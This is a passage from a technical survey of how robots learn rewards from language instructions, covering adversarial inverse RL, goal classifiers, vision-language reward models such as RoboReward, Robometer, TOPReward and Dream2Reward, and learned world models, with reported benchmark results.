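where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes this action. The learner already knows this probability and simply fills it in. Only $f$ has to come from training, so $f$ ends up describing the demonstrator.

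For example, suppose that the demonstrator takes some action half the time, and that $f$ has settled at the matching value, $\log 0.5$. If the agent takes the action only a quarter of the time, $D$ is $0.5/(0.5+0.25)$, or 0.67, and the discriminator judges that the action probably came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward is

$$
\log D - \log(1-D) = f - \log \pi(a\mid s) ,
$$

which is 0.69 here, so it takes the action more often. If it takes the action 80% of the time, the reward is $-0.47$ and it cuts back. At 50% the reward is zero and $D$ is 0.5, as in GAIL, but $f$ still holds the value $\log 0.5$. The term $-\log\pi$ is also the bonus for randomness that maximum-entropy IRL requires, so the agent moves towards the same behaviour that LC-RL's planner would compute.

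Fu, Luo and Levine prove that training this discriminator follows an importance-sampled version of the maximum-entropy gradient if the agent is optimal for the current reward. In practice the agent is never quite optimal, because training alternates between the two networks and updates each one only briefly before switching.

AIRL's discriminator classifies single steps, while an earlier proposal's classified whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine found that estimates from whole trajectories varied too much. They gave each method 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged ant running. The trajectory version scored 460.6, AIRL 1,238.6, GAIL 1,358.7 and the demonstrator 1,537.9. AIRL, which learns a reward, therefore did slightly worse on this task than GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations directly.

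### What the shaping term absorbs

An unrestricted $f$ isn't yet a useful reward. When training ends it equals $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. In maximum-entropy IRL this is the *advantage* of the action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, or how much better it is than the state's soft value. An advantage says that turning left at the hall table is good, which is true only in a house where the bowl is to the left. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

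$$
f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) .
$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. If actions have no random outcomes, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which matches this formula term by term. Fu, Luo and Levine prove that in this case, under the conditions given earlier for state-only rewards, $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

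For the robot and the fruit bowl, $h$ is high near the bowl and falls with distance. Because $h$ accounts for the demonstrator's preference for steps that shorten the route, $g$ only has to account for the bowl. In a new house, the user discards $h$, which depends on the old floor plan, and trains a new policy on $g$. LC-RL uses the dynamics to compute the same value function in its backward pass, whereas AIRL learns it from experience and replaces the forward pass with the agent's recorded visits.

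Fu, Luo and Levine tested AIRL in generated environments with 16 states, four actions, random transitions and a reward in only one state. With $g$ restricted to states, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it under new transitions performed optimally. When $g$ could also depend on the action, it absorbed the advantage, and the agent did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

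These proofs apply to training that has fully converged. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) points out that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that $f$ agrees with the environment's true reward. It therefore trains $f$ partly on the true rewards of the demonstrated steps, when these are available. They usually aren't available for household instructions, which is the reason for learning a reward.

### AGILE: examples of goals instead of demonstrations

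AGILE, the method of Bahdanau and colleagues, learns from pairs of an instruction and a finished state, such as "put a red circle above a blue square" and a picture of that arrangement. Nobody has to demonstrate how to reach the state. A classifier $D(c,s)$ estimates whether state $s$ fulfils instruction $c$. Its positive training examples are the pairs in the dataset, and its negative ones are the states the agent reaches while attempting an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 when $D(c,s) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise.

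This labelling works at first, because an untrained agent almost never completes an instruction. As the agent improves, more of the states it reaches are goals, but the classifier is still trained to reject them. The agent's picture of a red circle above a blue square is then labelled a failure, even though the same picture in the dataset is labelled a success. The classifier becomes less accurate, and the agent gets worse with it.

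Bahdanau and colleagues fixed this by ranking the agent's states by score before each update and using only the lowest-scoring 25% as negative examples, since any successes are probably among the rest. When they kept a larger share, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too small a share risks discarding near misses, which teach the classifier more than obvious failures do. They recommend adjusting the share for each task.

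The test environment, GridLU, is a five-by-five grid with blocks in three shapes and three colours. A formal grammar produced 990 instructions about the positions of the blocks and the agent. After training for 500 million steps, the AGILE agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, while an agent with access to the true reward and an additional training task reached 99.9%. AGILE did as well on instructions that the researchers had held out of training.

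AGILE even learned faster than an ordinary agent that received the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues think that the classifier's early mistakes helped. During the first 20 million steps, 20–50% of the rewards it gave were for states that didn't fulfil the instruction. The agent could therefore learn from rewards before it could complete a task, and the rewards became stricter as it improved. This partly addresses the exploration problem that made DQN fail in LC-RL's houses, where the reward was fixed from the start and an untrained agent almost never received any.

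AGILE needed a lot of data and practice. It used about 130,000 example goals for its best result and reached only 60% with 8,000. A physical robot that took one step per second would need almost 16 years for 500 million steps. AGILE's world, GridLU, has fewer than 400,000 states with three blocks on the grid, so an exact planner could have listed them all. The experiment therefore showed that a learner can do without the dynamics, but not that it can handle a domain too large for exact planning.

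Another experiment comes closer to that. The agent had to arrange four blocks in a shape such as a line, a square or a "snake", sometimes with four blocks of another colour also on the grid. Eight blocks can occupy the grid in about 76 million ways, not counting the agent's position. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for this task and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where the extra blocks obstructed it.

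Bahdanau and colleagues also tested whether the classifier remained useful after the dynamics changed. They trained as usual and then made all red squares immovable. Almost every instruction remained possible, since the agent could move the other block instead. On instructions that mentioned a red square, the success rate fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the classifier and kept training the agent on its rewards, which raised the rate to 69.3%.

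The reward was clearly still somewhat useful in the altered world, because the agent had no other feedback, but more than half of the loss remained. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes, which include classifier errors on unfamiliar arrangements and too little practice. It also changed only the rule for one kind of block, so the shapes and colours given to the classifier stayed the same.

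### Instructions that people wrote

All of these instructions came from grammars, whereas Zhou and Small used instructions written by people. They took them from Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through 90 photographed buildings, including homes, offices and churches. A simulator computed each of the 7,189 routes as the shortest path between two viewpoints, and three people each wrote directions for it. The directions average 29 words. In one example, the robot has to go indoors, take the hallway to the living room and wait to the right of a purple wall. Zhou and Small's method, LangGoalIRL, is a version of AIRL in which the reward, the shaping term and the policy all take the instruction as an input.

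AIRL alone did hardly better than copying because there were so few demonstrations for such varied language. Zhou and Small therefore trained a *goal generator*, a network that takes a walk as input and writes an instruction for it. If the agent sets out for the kitchen and ends up in a bedroom, it has failed at its task, but its walk is a correct execution of "go to the bedroom". Relabelling the walk with that instruction turns it into a new training example. Earlier methods could relabel goals easily when the goals were coordinates, but relabelling with a goal in words requires a network that can describe what happened.

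LangGoalIRL uses the generator in three ways. The generator writes two additional instructions for each demonstrated route. It also describes the agent's own walks, and the discriminator treats each walk and its description as a demonstration. Finally, the generator supplies new instructions for the agent to practise.

These techniques depend on one another. In familiar buildings, the success rate without any relabelling was 0.449. Using only the agent's relabelled walks as demonstrations lowered it to 0.427. The generator's wording then appeared only in positive examples, so the discriminator learned to reward any action that accompanied such wording. When the generator also wrote new instructions for the original demonstrations, its wording appeared in both positive and negative examples, and the success rate rose to 0.504. With all three uses of relabelling, the rate was 0.530.

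The table gives success rates after a million interactions with the environment. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal.

| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 0.231 | 0.253 |
| LC-RL, re-implemented with sampling | 0.359 | 0.216 |
| Policy cloning | 0.445 | 0.300 |
| AIRL with instructions, no relabelling | 0.449 | 0.308 |
| LangGoalIRL | 0.530 | 0.357 |
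| LangGoalIRL after practice in the new buildings | – | 0.491 |

The row for LC-RL reports a modified version of the 2019 method. Zhou and Small judged that the original's exact solver would not scale to their setting, so they trained the model with AIRL and a model-free algorithm, soft actor-critic. They kept mainly the way LC-RL's network combines the instruction with the pictures. The AIRL version in the fourth row differs only in an attention mechanism, which lets the network concentrate on the words relevant to the current view and raised the rate from 0.359 to 0.449. The comparison therefore measures the value of attention for long instructions and does not show how exact planning would have performed.

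The advantage over cloning is moderate, at 8.5 percentage points in familiar buildings and 5.7 in new ones. All these figures describe the trained policy, because the agent in a new building acts immediately, without consulting the reward. The last row is the only one in which the agent learned anything in the new buildings.

For that row, Zhou and Small first trained an agent to imitate the demonstrated routes without reading any instruction. This agent took 15,000 walks in the new buildings, and the goal generator described them. LangGoalIRL treated the descriptions and walks as demonstrations and practised for another million interactions, updating both the reward and the policy. Nobody provided instructions or routes for these buildings. When the walks were random instead, the success rate was 0.347, slightly lower than with no practice.

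A million further interactions are a lot for a robot in a new place. At five seconds per move, they would take about 58 days, or about five days in each of the 11 buildings. Training in simulation avoids this delay, but requires someone to have already photographed and mapped the buildings.

Movement in Room-to-Room is also much simpler than in a real building. The agent chooses one of at most 13 nearby viewpoints, each with a panorama taken by a camera, and appears there without having to steer around obstacles. Other researchers had used the map of connected viewpoints to compute the shortest route between every pair. One such system, which was also given the best action at every step of training, reached 0.621 in familiar buildings and 0.645 in new ones. Zhou and Small regard this as a possible upper bound rather than a fair competitor, because it relies on information that their agent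 lacks.

However, exact IRL would need more than a list of viewpoints here. An instruction such as "Go past the sofa and turn right" describes a route, so two agents at the same viewpoint may deserve different rewards depending on how they got there. Zhou and Small therefore define the state as everything the agent has seen so far. With 13 choices at every step, there are up to 4.8 million possible six-move walks. Human instructions thus make the domain less tractable even when the building is small.

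### Using demonstrations to reduce exploration

In these methods, the learner spends much of its practice finding out which behaviour is good under the current reward, and it must do this again as the reward changes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this makes an easy problem hard, because the learner searches for good behaviour without using the demonstrations it already has.

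Their solution is to start the agent's practice runs from states that the demonstrator visited. In the earlier example, the goal is ten steps away, there are four possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of actions reaches the goal. An agent acting at random has about one chance in a million of reaching it from the usual start, but one in four from the last demonstrated state before the goal. Once the agent has learned that step, it can start one state earlier and again needs to find only one action. The total practice then grows in proportion to the length of the route instead of exponentially. Swamy and colleagues prove that an exponential saving of this kind is possible in theory, and report faster learning on simulated control tasks.

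This requires a simulator that the learner can set to a demonstrated state, which isn't possible in a real house. An agent that practises only from good states may also not learn to recover from its own mistakes. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for resets. The agent starts normally but trains on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which still direct it towards useful states.

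Neither method was designed for instructions, and both help most when the demonstrations are of the task being learned. An agent practising a new command in a new house has no demonstrated states to start from, so it would need something like Zhou and Small's invented demonstrations.

### A robot arm that doesn't need to explore

Language-conditioned IRL has also been used on physical robots, in tasks where prediction is easy. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a seven-jointed arm to hand over a coffee mug according to conversational preferences such as "stay away from the laptop". They kept LC-RL's maximum-entropy objective and estimated its normalising integral by importance sampling, following earlier work on robot arms.

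Masked IRL aims to reduce the amount of data needed to learn a reward. If a robot arm avoids the laptop in every demonstration but also happens to stay near the person, a reward network may learn either preference. Masked IRL uses a language model to identify which parts of the state matter for the instruction. Training then adds random noise to the other parts, one at a time, and penalises the reward network if its output changes. Deleting those parts instead worked poorly because the language model sometimes marked a relevant one as irrelevant.

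The language model also clarifies vague commands by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. If someone says "stay away" and the arm's path bends around the table, the command probably refers to the table. The model identified the intended command 76.4% of the time.

In simulation, LC-RL's objective without the masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. The researchers then guided a real arm by hand to collect 1,200 demonstrations. For preferences absent from training, trajectories chosen using Masked IRL's learned reward fell short of the best available trajectory by 44.8% less than those chosen using LC-RL's. As in Zhou and Small's experiment, "LC-RL" here means a re-implementation without exact planning.

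Hwang and colleagues' set-up implies a simple transition rule, though they don't write one down. The state consists of 19 numbers: the position and orientation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. Only the hand moves during a run. To create training trajectories in simulation, the program takes the shortest path between two points and bends it with smooth random changes to the joint angles. The geometry of the arm then determines where the hand goes. The program can therefore produce plausible alternatives to a demonstration with little computation and without an agent that learns by trial and error.

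Afterwards, the system uses the reward to score a set of existing trajectories and pick the best one, so the reward doesn't guide any exploration either. This avoids the failure that LC-RL's reward had with DQN, but it works because the arm can reliably follow a path that a program generated in advance. If the mug could spill or the person reached for it, the arm's geometry would not be enough, because the program would also have to predict how the coffee or the person would move.

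## Judging success directly instead of explaining demonstrations

LC-RL trains its reward by making the demonstrations more probable than the other things the demonstrator could have done, and this comparison requires a planner. But someone who watches a robot put a cup on a shelf can tell that it succeeded without considering other routes it could have taken. A *vision-language reward model* learns to make this kind of judgement. Given a video and an instruction, it scores how well the video fulfils the instruction.

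Training such a model is ordinary supervised learning. Given $N$ videos $\tau_i$, each with an instruction $\ell_i$ and a label $y_i$, the learner minimises

$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{loss}\bigl(r_\theta(\tau_i,\ell_i),\,y_i\bigr) .
$$

Every term concerns an existing video, so, as with the ranking method T-REX, the learner doesn't need to plan when $\theta$ changes. The videos can come from hundreds of kitchens whose dynamics nobody has written down. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that, unlike IRL, a direct score can assess an attempt that looks nothing like the demonstration.

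The hard part is now getting labeled failures. AGILE's classifier learned from failures an agent produced while practicing, but a model trained only on recordings needs recorded failures, which are scarce. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of about a million robot recordings, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on these could learn to give every attempt the highest score. Much of the recent work therefore creates examples of failure from successful recordings.

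### Scoring whole attempts from one to five

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) scores each attempt once, when it ends. A score of 1 means that nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 4 means that the attempt missed one minor requirement, and 5 means that the final state meets every requirement.

The researchers create failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video would earn partial credit for "Place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did move the pepper, and none for "clean the pot on the stove". A vision-language model describes each video, language models propose the new instructions, and an automatic check then discards any instructions whose scores don't fit the scale. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so the robot appears to stop partway through. They add real failures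 from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts at many tasks. This gave 45,072 training examples.

Lee and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the version of each with the lowest mean absolute error on separate validation videos,

$$
\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i| ,
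$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted score and $r_i$ the correct one. An error of 1 means that the model is off by one point on average.

Adding artificial failures to the training data reduced the smaller model's error on the test set from 1.450 to 0.845. With all the artificial failures except the shortened videos, the error was 1.075. On test videos from RoboArena alone, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases, presumably because the training data already included real failures from that source.

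The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples with human-checked scores. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 models tested, 0.665, narrowly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, had an error of 0.906. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. These errors are averages, and results varied widely between robots. On videos of one two-armed robot, the larger RoboReward model was off by 1.394 points.

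### Scoring every frame

A score that arrives only at the end doesn't tell the robot which part of the attempt went wrong. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model that returns a score for every frame. They used over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures, and minimised the sum of three losses:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} .
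$$

The *progress loss* applies mainly to successful demonstrations. Frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames has the target $p_t = t/T$, so the halfway frame counts as 50% progress. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and gives each bin $i$ a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$. Its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} q_{t,i}\log \hat p_{t,i} ,
$$

where $q_{t,i}$ divides the target between the two nearest bins. The *success loss* trains a yes-or-no output, with "yes" as the correct answer only for the last frame.

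These targets make little sense for a failed attempt, since nobody can say what percentage of a task a robot has completed when it has just spilled the coffee. But a failure is clearly worse than a success at the same task. The *preference loss* uses this fact by showing the model two videos and training it to pick the better one:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(u) & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr) & \text{if the second is better,} \end{cases}
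$$

where $u$ is the model's output for the pair and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. In T-REX, such comparisons define the reward itself. In Robometer they train a separate output, and the progress score benefits because both outputs share a network.

Some pairs consist of a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks with one instruction, and the video that doesn't match the instruction also gets a progress target of zero throughout. The remaining pairs are made with video rewind, which *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had used to train a reward from a small number of demonstrations. For example, a ten-frame video of a robot lifting a mug can run forward to frame 8 and then backward to frame 4. The progress targets rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and then fall to 0.4, as if the robot had lifted the mug and then lowered it.

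Rewinding requires no new recordings, but it can produce physically impossible videos. A mug that slips from a gripper falls and may break, but a rewound video shows it moving smoothly back along its path. Wang and colleagues object that reversed videos may not resemble real mistakes or the way robots recover from them.

Liang and colleagues measured each ingredient's effect using videos from robots, rooms and camera angles that were new to the model. *Value-order correlation* (VOC) measures whether scores rise steadily during successful videos. Kendall's $\tau$ measures whether the final scores correctly rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Both range from −1 to 1.

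| Training | VOC | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Full method, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Full method, with a larger version of ReWiND's network | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The model trained on progress alone follows successful videos almost perfectly but is poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. The last row suggests that a million recordings aren't enough without a pretrained vision-language model. ReWiND's network was designed for small datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it does on them.

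### Using the probability of "True"

*TOPReward* avoids reward training altogether. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give an existing vision-language model the video so far, together with a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction. They don't let the model write an answer. Instead they read off the probability that its next word would be "True", and define the reward after frame $t$ as

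$$
r_t = \log p(\text{“True”} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}) .
$$

If this probability rises from 2% halfway through to 20% at the end, the reward rises from −3.9 to −1.6.

An earlier method, GVL, asked the model to write a percentage for each frame, which many open models do badly. On successful videos from ManiRewardBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, GVL had a VOC of 0.316 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. TOPReward reached 0.942 with the same model, and Robometer reached 0.858.

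These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Liang and colleagues, who measured a VOC of only 0.40 and a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.13 for TOPReward on their own videos. The two teams also used slightly different correlation formulas. Chen and colleagues found that putting the prompt in chat format can substantially lower TOPReward's scores, and suggest that this may explain its poor results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires that format. Anyone using the method should probably test it on videos from their own robot first.

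TOPReward has so far helped robots copy demonstrations rather than practise. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and gave each step the weight

$$
w_t = \min\bigl(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\ 2\bigr) ,
$$

where $r_{t-1}$ is the previous sampled score. A step that raises the score by 3 counts 1.8 times, and one that lowers it by 3 counts 0.55 times. Over ten trials per task, with partial credit for completed subtasks, the total rose from 28.7 out of 60 with plain copying to 40.7 with the weights. The robot improved on every task, but each task still needed its own demonstrations.

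### Results from practice on real robots

RoboReward and Robometer have both served as rewards for robots learning by trial and error. Each experiment used an algorithm called DSRL to improve a general-purpose policy that had already learned from many demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 20 trials after practice.

| Task | Before practice | RoboReward | Robometer | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Human scores | Robot steps |
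|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | – | 10% | 75% | 6,000 |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | – | 45% | 90% | 6,000 |
| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% | – | – | 10,000 |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% | – | – | 10,000 |

Lee and colleagues carried out the first two experiments, and Liang and colleagues the other two. Liang and colleagues' robot took at most 45 minutes to complete its 10,000 practice steps on the one-stage task, whereas AGILE needed 500 million steps in its grid of blocks. Nobody had to model the arm, the drawer or the toy.

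Some of the differences are uncertain because there were only 20 trials. The drawer opened in 16 after practice with RoboReward and in 18 after practice with human scores, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gains over the starting policies are much larger. Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward model, which ranked attempts better than the larger one in their tests but did worse in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

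Liang and colleagues observed that RoboReward did worse in their experiments because it often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The same scores decided when an attempt was over, so the robot stopped early and learned to repeat the mistake. In the two-stage task, wrongly scoring the first stage as a success could also move the robot to the second stage too soon.

### A missed grasp and a second attempt

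Suppose a robot has to pick a medicine bottle out of a bin. Its gripper closes on nothing, it backs away, and it succeeds on the second attempt. If progress is measured only by elapsed time, the score rises even during the failed attempt.

Wang and colleagues instead train their progress model on recordings in which people have marked the stages of the task and the frames that contain errors. Normally the target rises at a constant rate $a$ within a stage. Let $v$ be the progress just before an error that lasts $L$ frames. During the error the target falls in each frame by

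$$
b = \min\!\left(a,\ \frac{v}{L}\right) ,
$$

so it never falls faster than it was rising and never drops below zero. Afterwards it rises at the new rate

$$
a' = \frac{B - (v - bL)}{n} ,
$$

where $B$ is the progress due at the end of the stage and $n$ is the number of frames left in it.

In this example, picking up the bottle takes 100 frames and counts for 40% of the whole task, so $a = 0.004$. The error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. Just before the error, $v$ is 0.16 and $v/L$ is 0.008, so the target falls by 0.004 per frame during the error and reaches 0.08. It must then rise by 0.008 per frame to reach 0.40 in the remaining 40 frames.

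| Frame | What the robot is doing | Target with the error marked | Target based on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaching for the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Closing its gripper on nothing | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 60 | Starting again | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 80 | Closing in on the bottle | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | Holding the bottle | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the robot's reward is the change in progress, the missed grasp gives it a reward of −0.08 under the first set of targets and +0.08 under the second. The size of the penalty is a convention, since nobody has measured how much progress a missed grasp undoes. But the first set correctly makes the reward negative, and the robot gets credit for recovering.

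Such labels require human work. Wang and colleagues' dataset has 3,156 recordings of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and 263 of the recordings contain marked mistakes. On the bottle task, their model's predictions were off by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.035 for SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, but SARM was slightly better at ordering the frames. All the recordings end in success, so they don't test whether the model recognises a mistake that the robot can't undo. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a robot with these scores.

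Robometer behaves similarly without training on frame-by-frame error labels. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's score rises as the arm approaches and falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's score stays high.

### Elapsed time and near misses

Progress models often learn by assuming that later frames are closer to the goal. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this can mislead. A robot carefully lining up a key with a lock may make real progress while the picture hardly changes, and one waving its arm about changes the picture without making progress. If a robot has to put several identical blocks in a box, picking up the first looks much like picking up the second, so a model without memory can't tell how far the robot has got.

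VOC can't detect this problem. A program that ignored the video and returned $t/T$ would score a perfect 1, while a model that correctly lowered its score after a dropped cup would get a lower VOC. A better test is to change the instruction and keep the same video. Chen and colleagues found that TOPReward's average reward for successful videos fell from −1.68 with the right instruction to −5.04 with a wrong one, so the reward doesn't depend only on how much of the video has passed.

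They also matched 20 videos with 20 instructions and measured what share of the total normalised score went to the correct pairs. TOPReward's share was 0.420 and Robometer's was 0.149, where chance would give 0.05. In Liang and colleagues' version of this test, which used different videos, Robometer did best. Each team's model did best on its own test, which is a reason to wait for independent comparisons.

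A useful model can also score poorly against time-based labels. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress from a single frame, sometimes with the first frame for reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error against time-based labels was 0.302, down from 0.378 before training. But always answering 0.5 would give an error of only 0.273 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames are. The model's scores still helped simulated robots improve on the policies they had learned by imitation, and helped more than the two other kinds of reward that Wu and colleagues trained.

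Near misses are also difficult to judge because a cup standing on the edge of a shelf and one about to fall off may differ by a few pixels. Robometer processes eight frames at a time, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that sparse sampling can miss small but important events, such as an unstable grasp. They recommend adding touch and force sensors, which can detect some things a camera can't. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 attempts by a robot arm, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, averaged 0.81 out of 1 but was only 0.58 for folding a towel.

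A robot gains no extra reward for finishing a task if the model already accepts a near miss as success. If the model instead gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure, the robot gets no credit for coming close. Lee and colleagues tested the second problem on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as quickly as those trained on the simulator's true reward, and much faster than those trained on a learned reward that only distinguished success from failure. Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate scores generally led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

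### High scores without success

Once a robot starts to practise, its reward model has to score many unusual situations. The robot repeats whatever earns a high score, so a behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly can become common, even if it is rare in recorded videos.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed this in simulation in *Dream2Reward*. They trained a robot arm from scratch to close a microwave door, using scores from a progress model called Robo-Dopamine. During the 300,000 steps, the scores often rose when the door was no closer to being shut. The 20% of saved policies with the highest scores succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts. With the Dream2Reward model's scores, the figure was 100%.

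Some ways of turning a score into a reward make exploitation easier. Suppose a robot receives its progress score at every step and the attempt ends when it succeeds. Hovering near the goal for 100 steps with a score of 0.8 earns a discounted return of about 51 with $\gamma = 0.99$, while finishing at once earns 1. If the robot instead receives only the change in its score, hovering earns nothing. This is close to the potential-based shaping described earlier, with progress as the potential. However, the robot can still gain reward by reaching a state whose score is too high.

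Dream2Reward scores the robot's movement instead of its position. From the instruction and the last few frames, it predicts how a numerical summary of the image would change over the next half-second if the robot were succeeding. Let $v$ be the predicted change and $u$ the actual one. The main part of the reward is

$$
\cos(u,v)\,\exp\!\left(-\left|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\right|\right) .
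$$

The cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second factor is 1 if the changes are equally large and 1/2 if one is twice as large as the other. A robot that stands still therefore gets a low reward, even near the goal.

The predictor learned only from successful recordings, without labels for progress or failure. On 400 recordings from a real robot, Dream2Reward separated successful from failed attempts about as well as Robometer. Given one of each at random, Dream2Reward scored the successful attempt higher 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, which is worse than guessing.

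Under this approach, a robot that finds a quicker or different way to close the door may receive a lower reward because it doesn't move as the demonstrators did. In this respect, Dream2Reward returns to comparing behaviour with demonstrations, though it doesn't need a planner to do so.

The microwave experiment also doesn't show that progress models always fail. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer, whose training included many failures and rewound videos, sped up learning on the same kind of simulated task.

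### Instructions about manner

A final image can't show whether the instruction "Put the cup down slowly" was followed. RoboReward's scale rates the final state, so a cup put down gently and one banged down in the same place should get the same score. Robometer covers the whole attempt but samples eight evenly spaced frames from it, whatever its length, so a five-second movement can produce the same eight pictures as a fifty-second one. Liang and colleagues fixed the number of frames so that the model couldn't use a video's length as a clue to its quality. That is sensible for most instructions, but it removes the information needed to judge "slowly".

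Dream2Reward responds to speed because it measures change over half a second. But it may treat a robot that obeys "slowly" as stuck unless its training data include slow movements with matching instructions.

Demonstrations have an advantage here because they show how to do something as well as what to achieve. Masked IRL could learn "stay away from the laptop" by giving low rewards to positions near the laptop all along the path. A reward for slowness would need the robot's speed as an input, which single images, like those in LC-RL, don't provide. A reward model trained on success could also judge how a task is done, but it would need frames with known timing and pairs of videos that differ only in how the robot moves. Relabelling could help create these pairs, because a video of a quick movement can serve as a failure for the same instruction with "slowly" added.

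### What the robot still has to find

A reward model can detect success even when the dynamics are unknown, but this helps only if the robot sometimes succeeds or comes close. A robot that practises with such a model therefore has the same exploration problem as DQN in LC-RL's houses.

The real-robot experiments of 2026 began from a much better position. Lee and colleagues' robot could take up to 70 steps per attempt, so its 6,000 steps gave it at least 85 attempts. Its starting success rate was 5%, so it would have succeeded about four times on average even if it had learned nothing. In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues similarly start the robot on a new variation of a task with a policy that has already learned related tasks from demonstrations. They report that practice made policies for a real two-armed robot five times better.

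Without a good starting policy, learning takes much longer. Liang and colleagues also trained simulated robots from scratch on two tasks. A version of Robometer trained on related simulated tasks cut the practice needed by a factor of two to four. That is a useful saving, but Liang and colleagues had chosen tasks that a robot could eventually learn from a simple success signal alone.

The success rates also don't reflect the human labor and delayed feedback involved in practice. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the model determined when an attempt had succeeded, but a person still had to put the objects back. The survey notes that large vision-language models are often too slow to consult at every step of a robot's movement. Wu and colleagues therefore request a new score only every few steps and reuse the old one in between, so the score may not reflect a mistake until several steps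 later.

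## Planning and training in a learned model of the environment

A robot with a reward model still has to practise to find actions that succeed. A planner could avoid much of that practice if it knew the dynamics. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a kitchen, but a neural network can learn from recordings to predict what happens there. Such a network, called a *world model*, uses what the robot sees now and a sequence of actions to predict what the robot will see next.

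Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write this as a probability distribution over the next $H$ states,

$$
p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\ a_{t:t+H-1},\ \ell) ,
$$

where $x_t$ is the current state (usually just the camera image), $a_{t:t+H-1}$ are the planned actions and $\ell$ is an instruction, which many models leave out. Their definition excludes networks that merely generate plausible videos, because the prediction has to change correctly when the actions change. If the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup, the predicted video should show it closing on air.

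A world model trained on recorded data serves as a rough simulator that the learner can start from any recorded image. This gives the learner much stronger access to the environment than the recordings alone, but only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

### LOReL: imagining the result before acting

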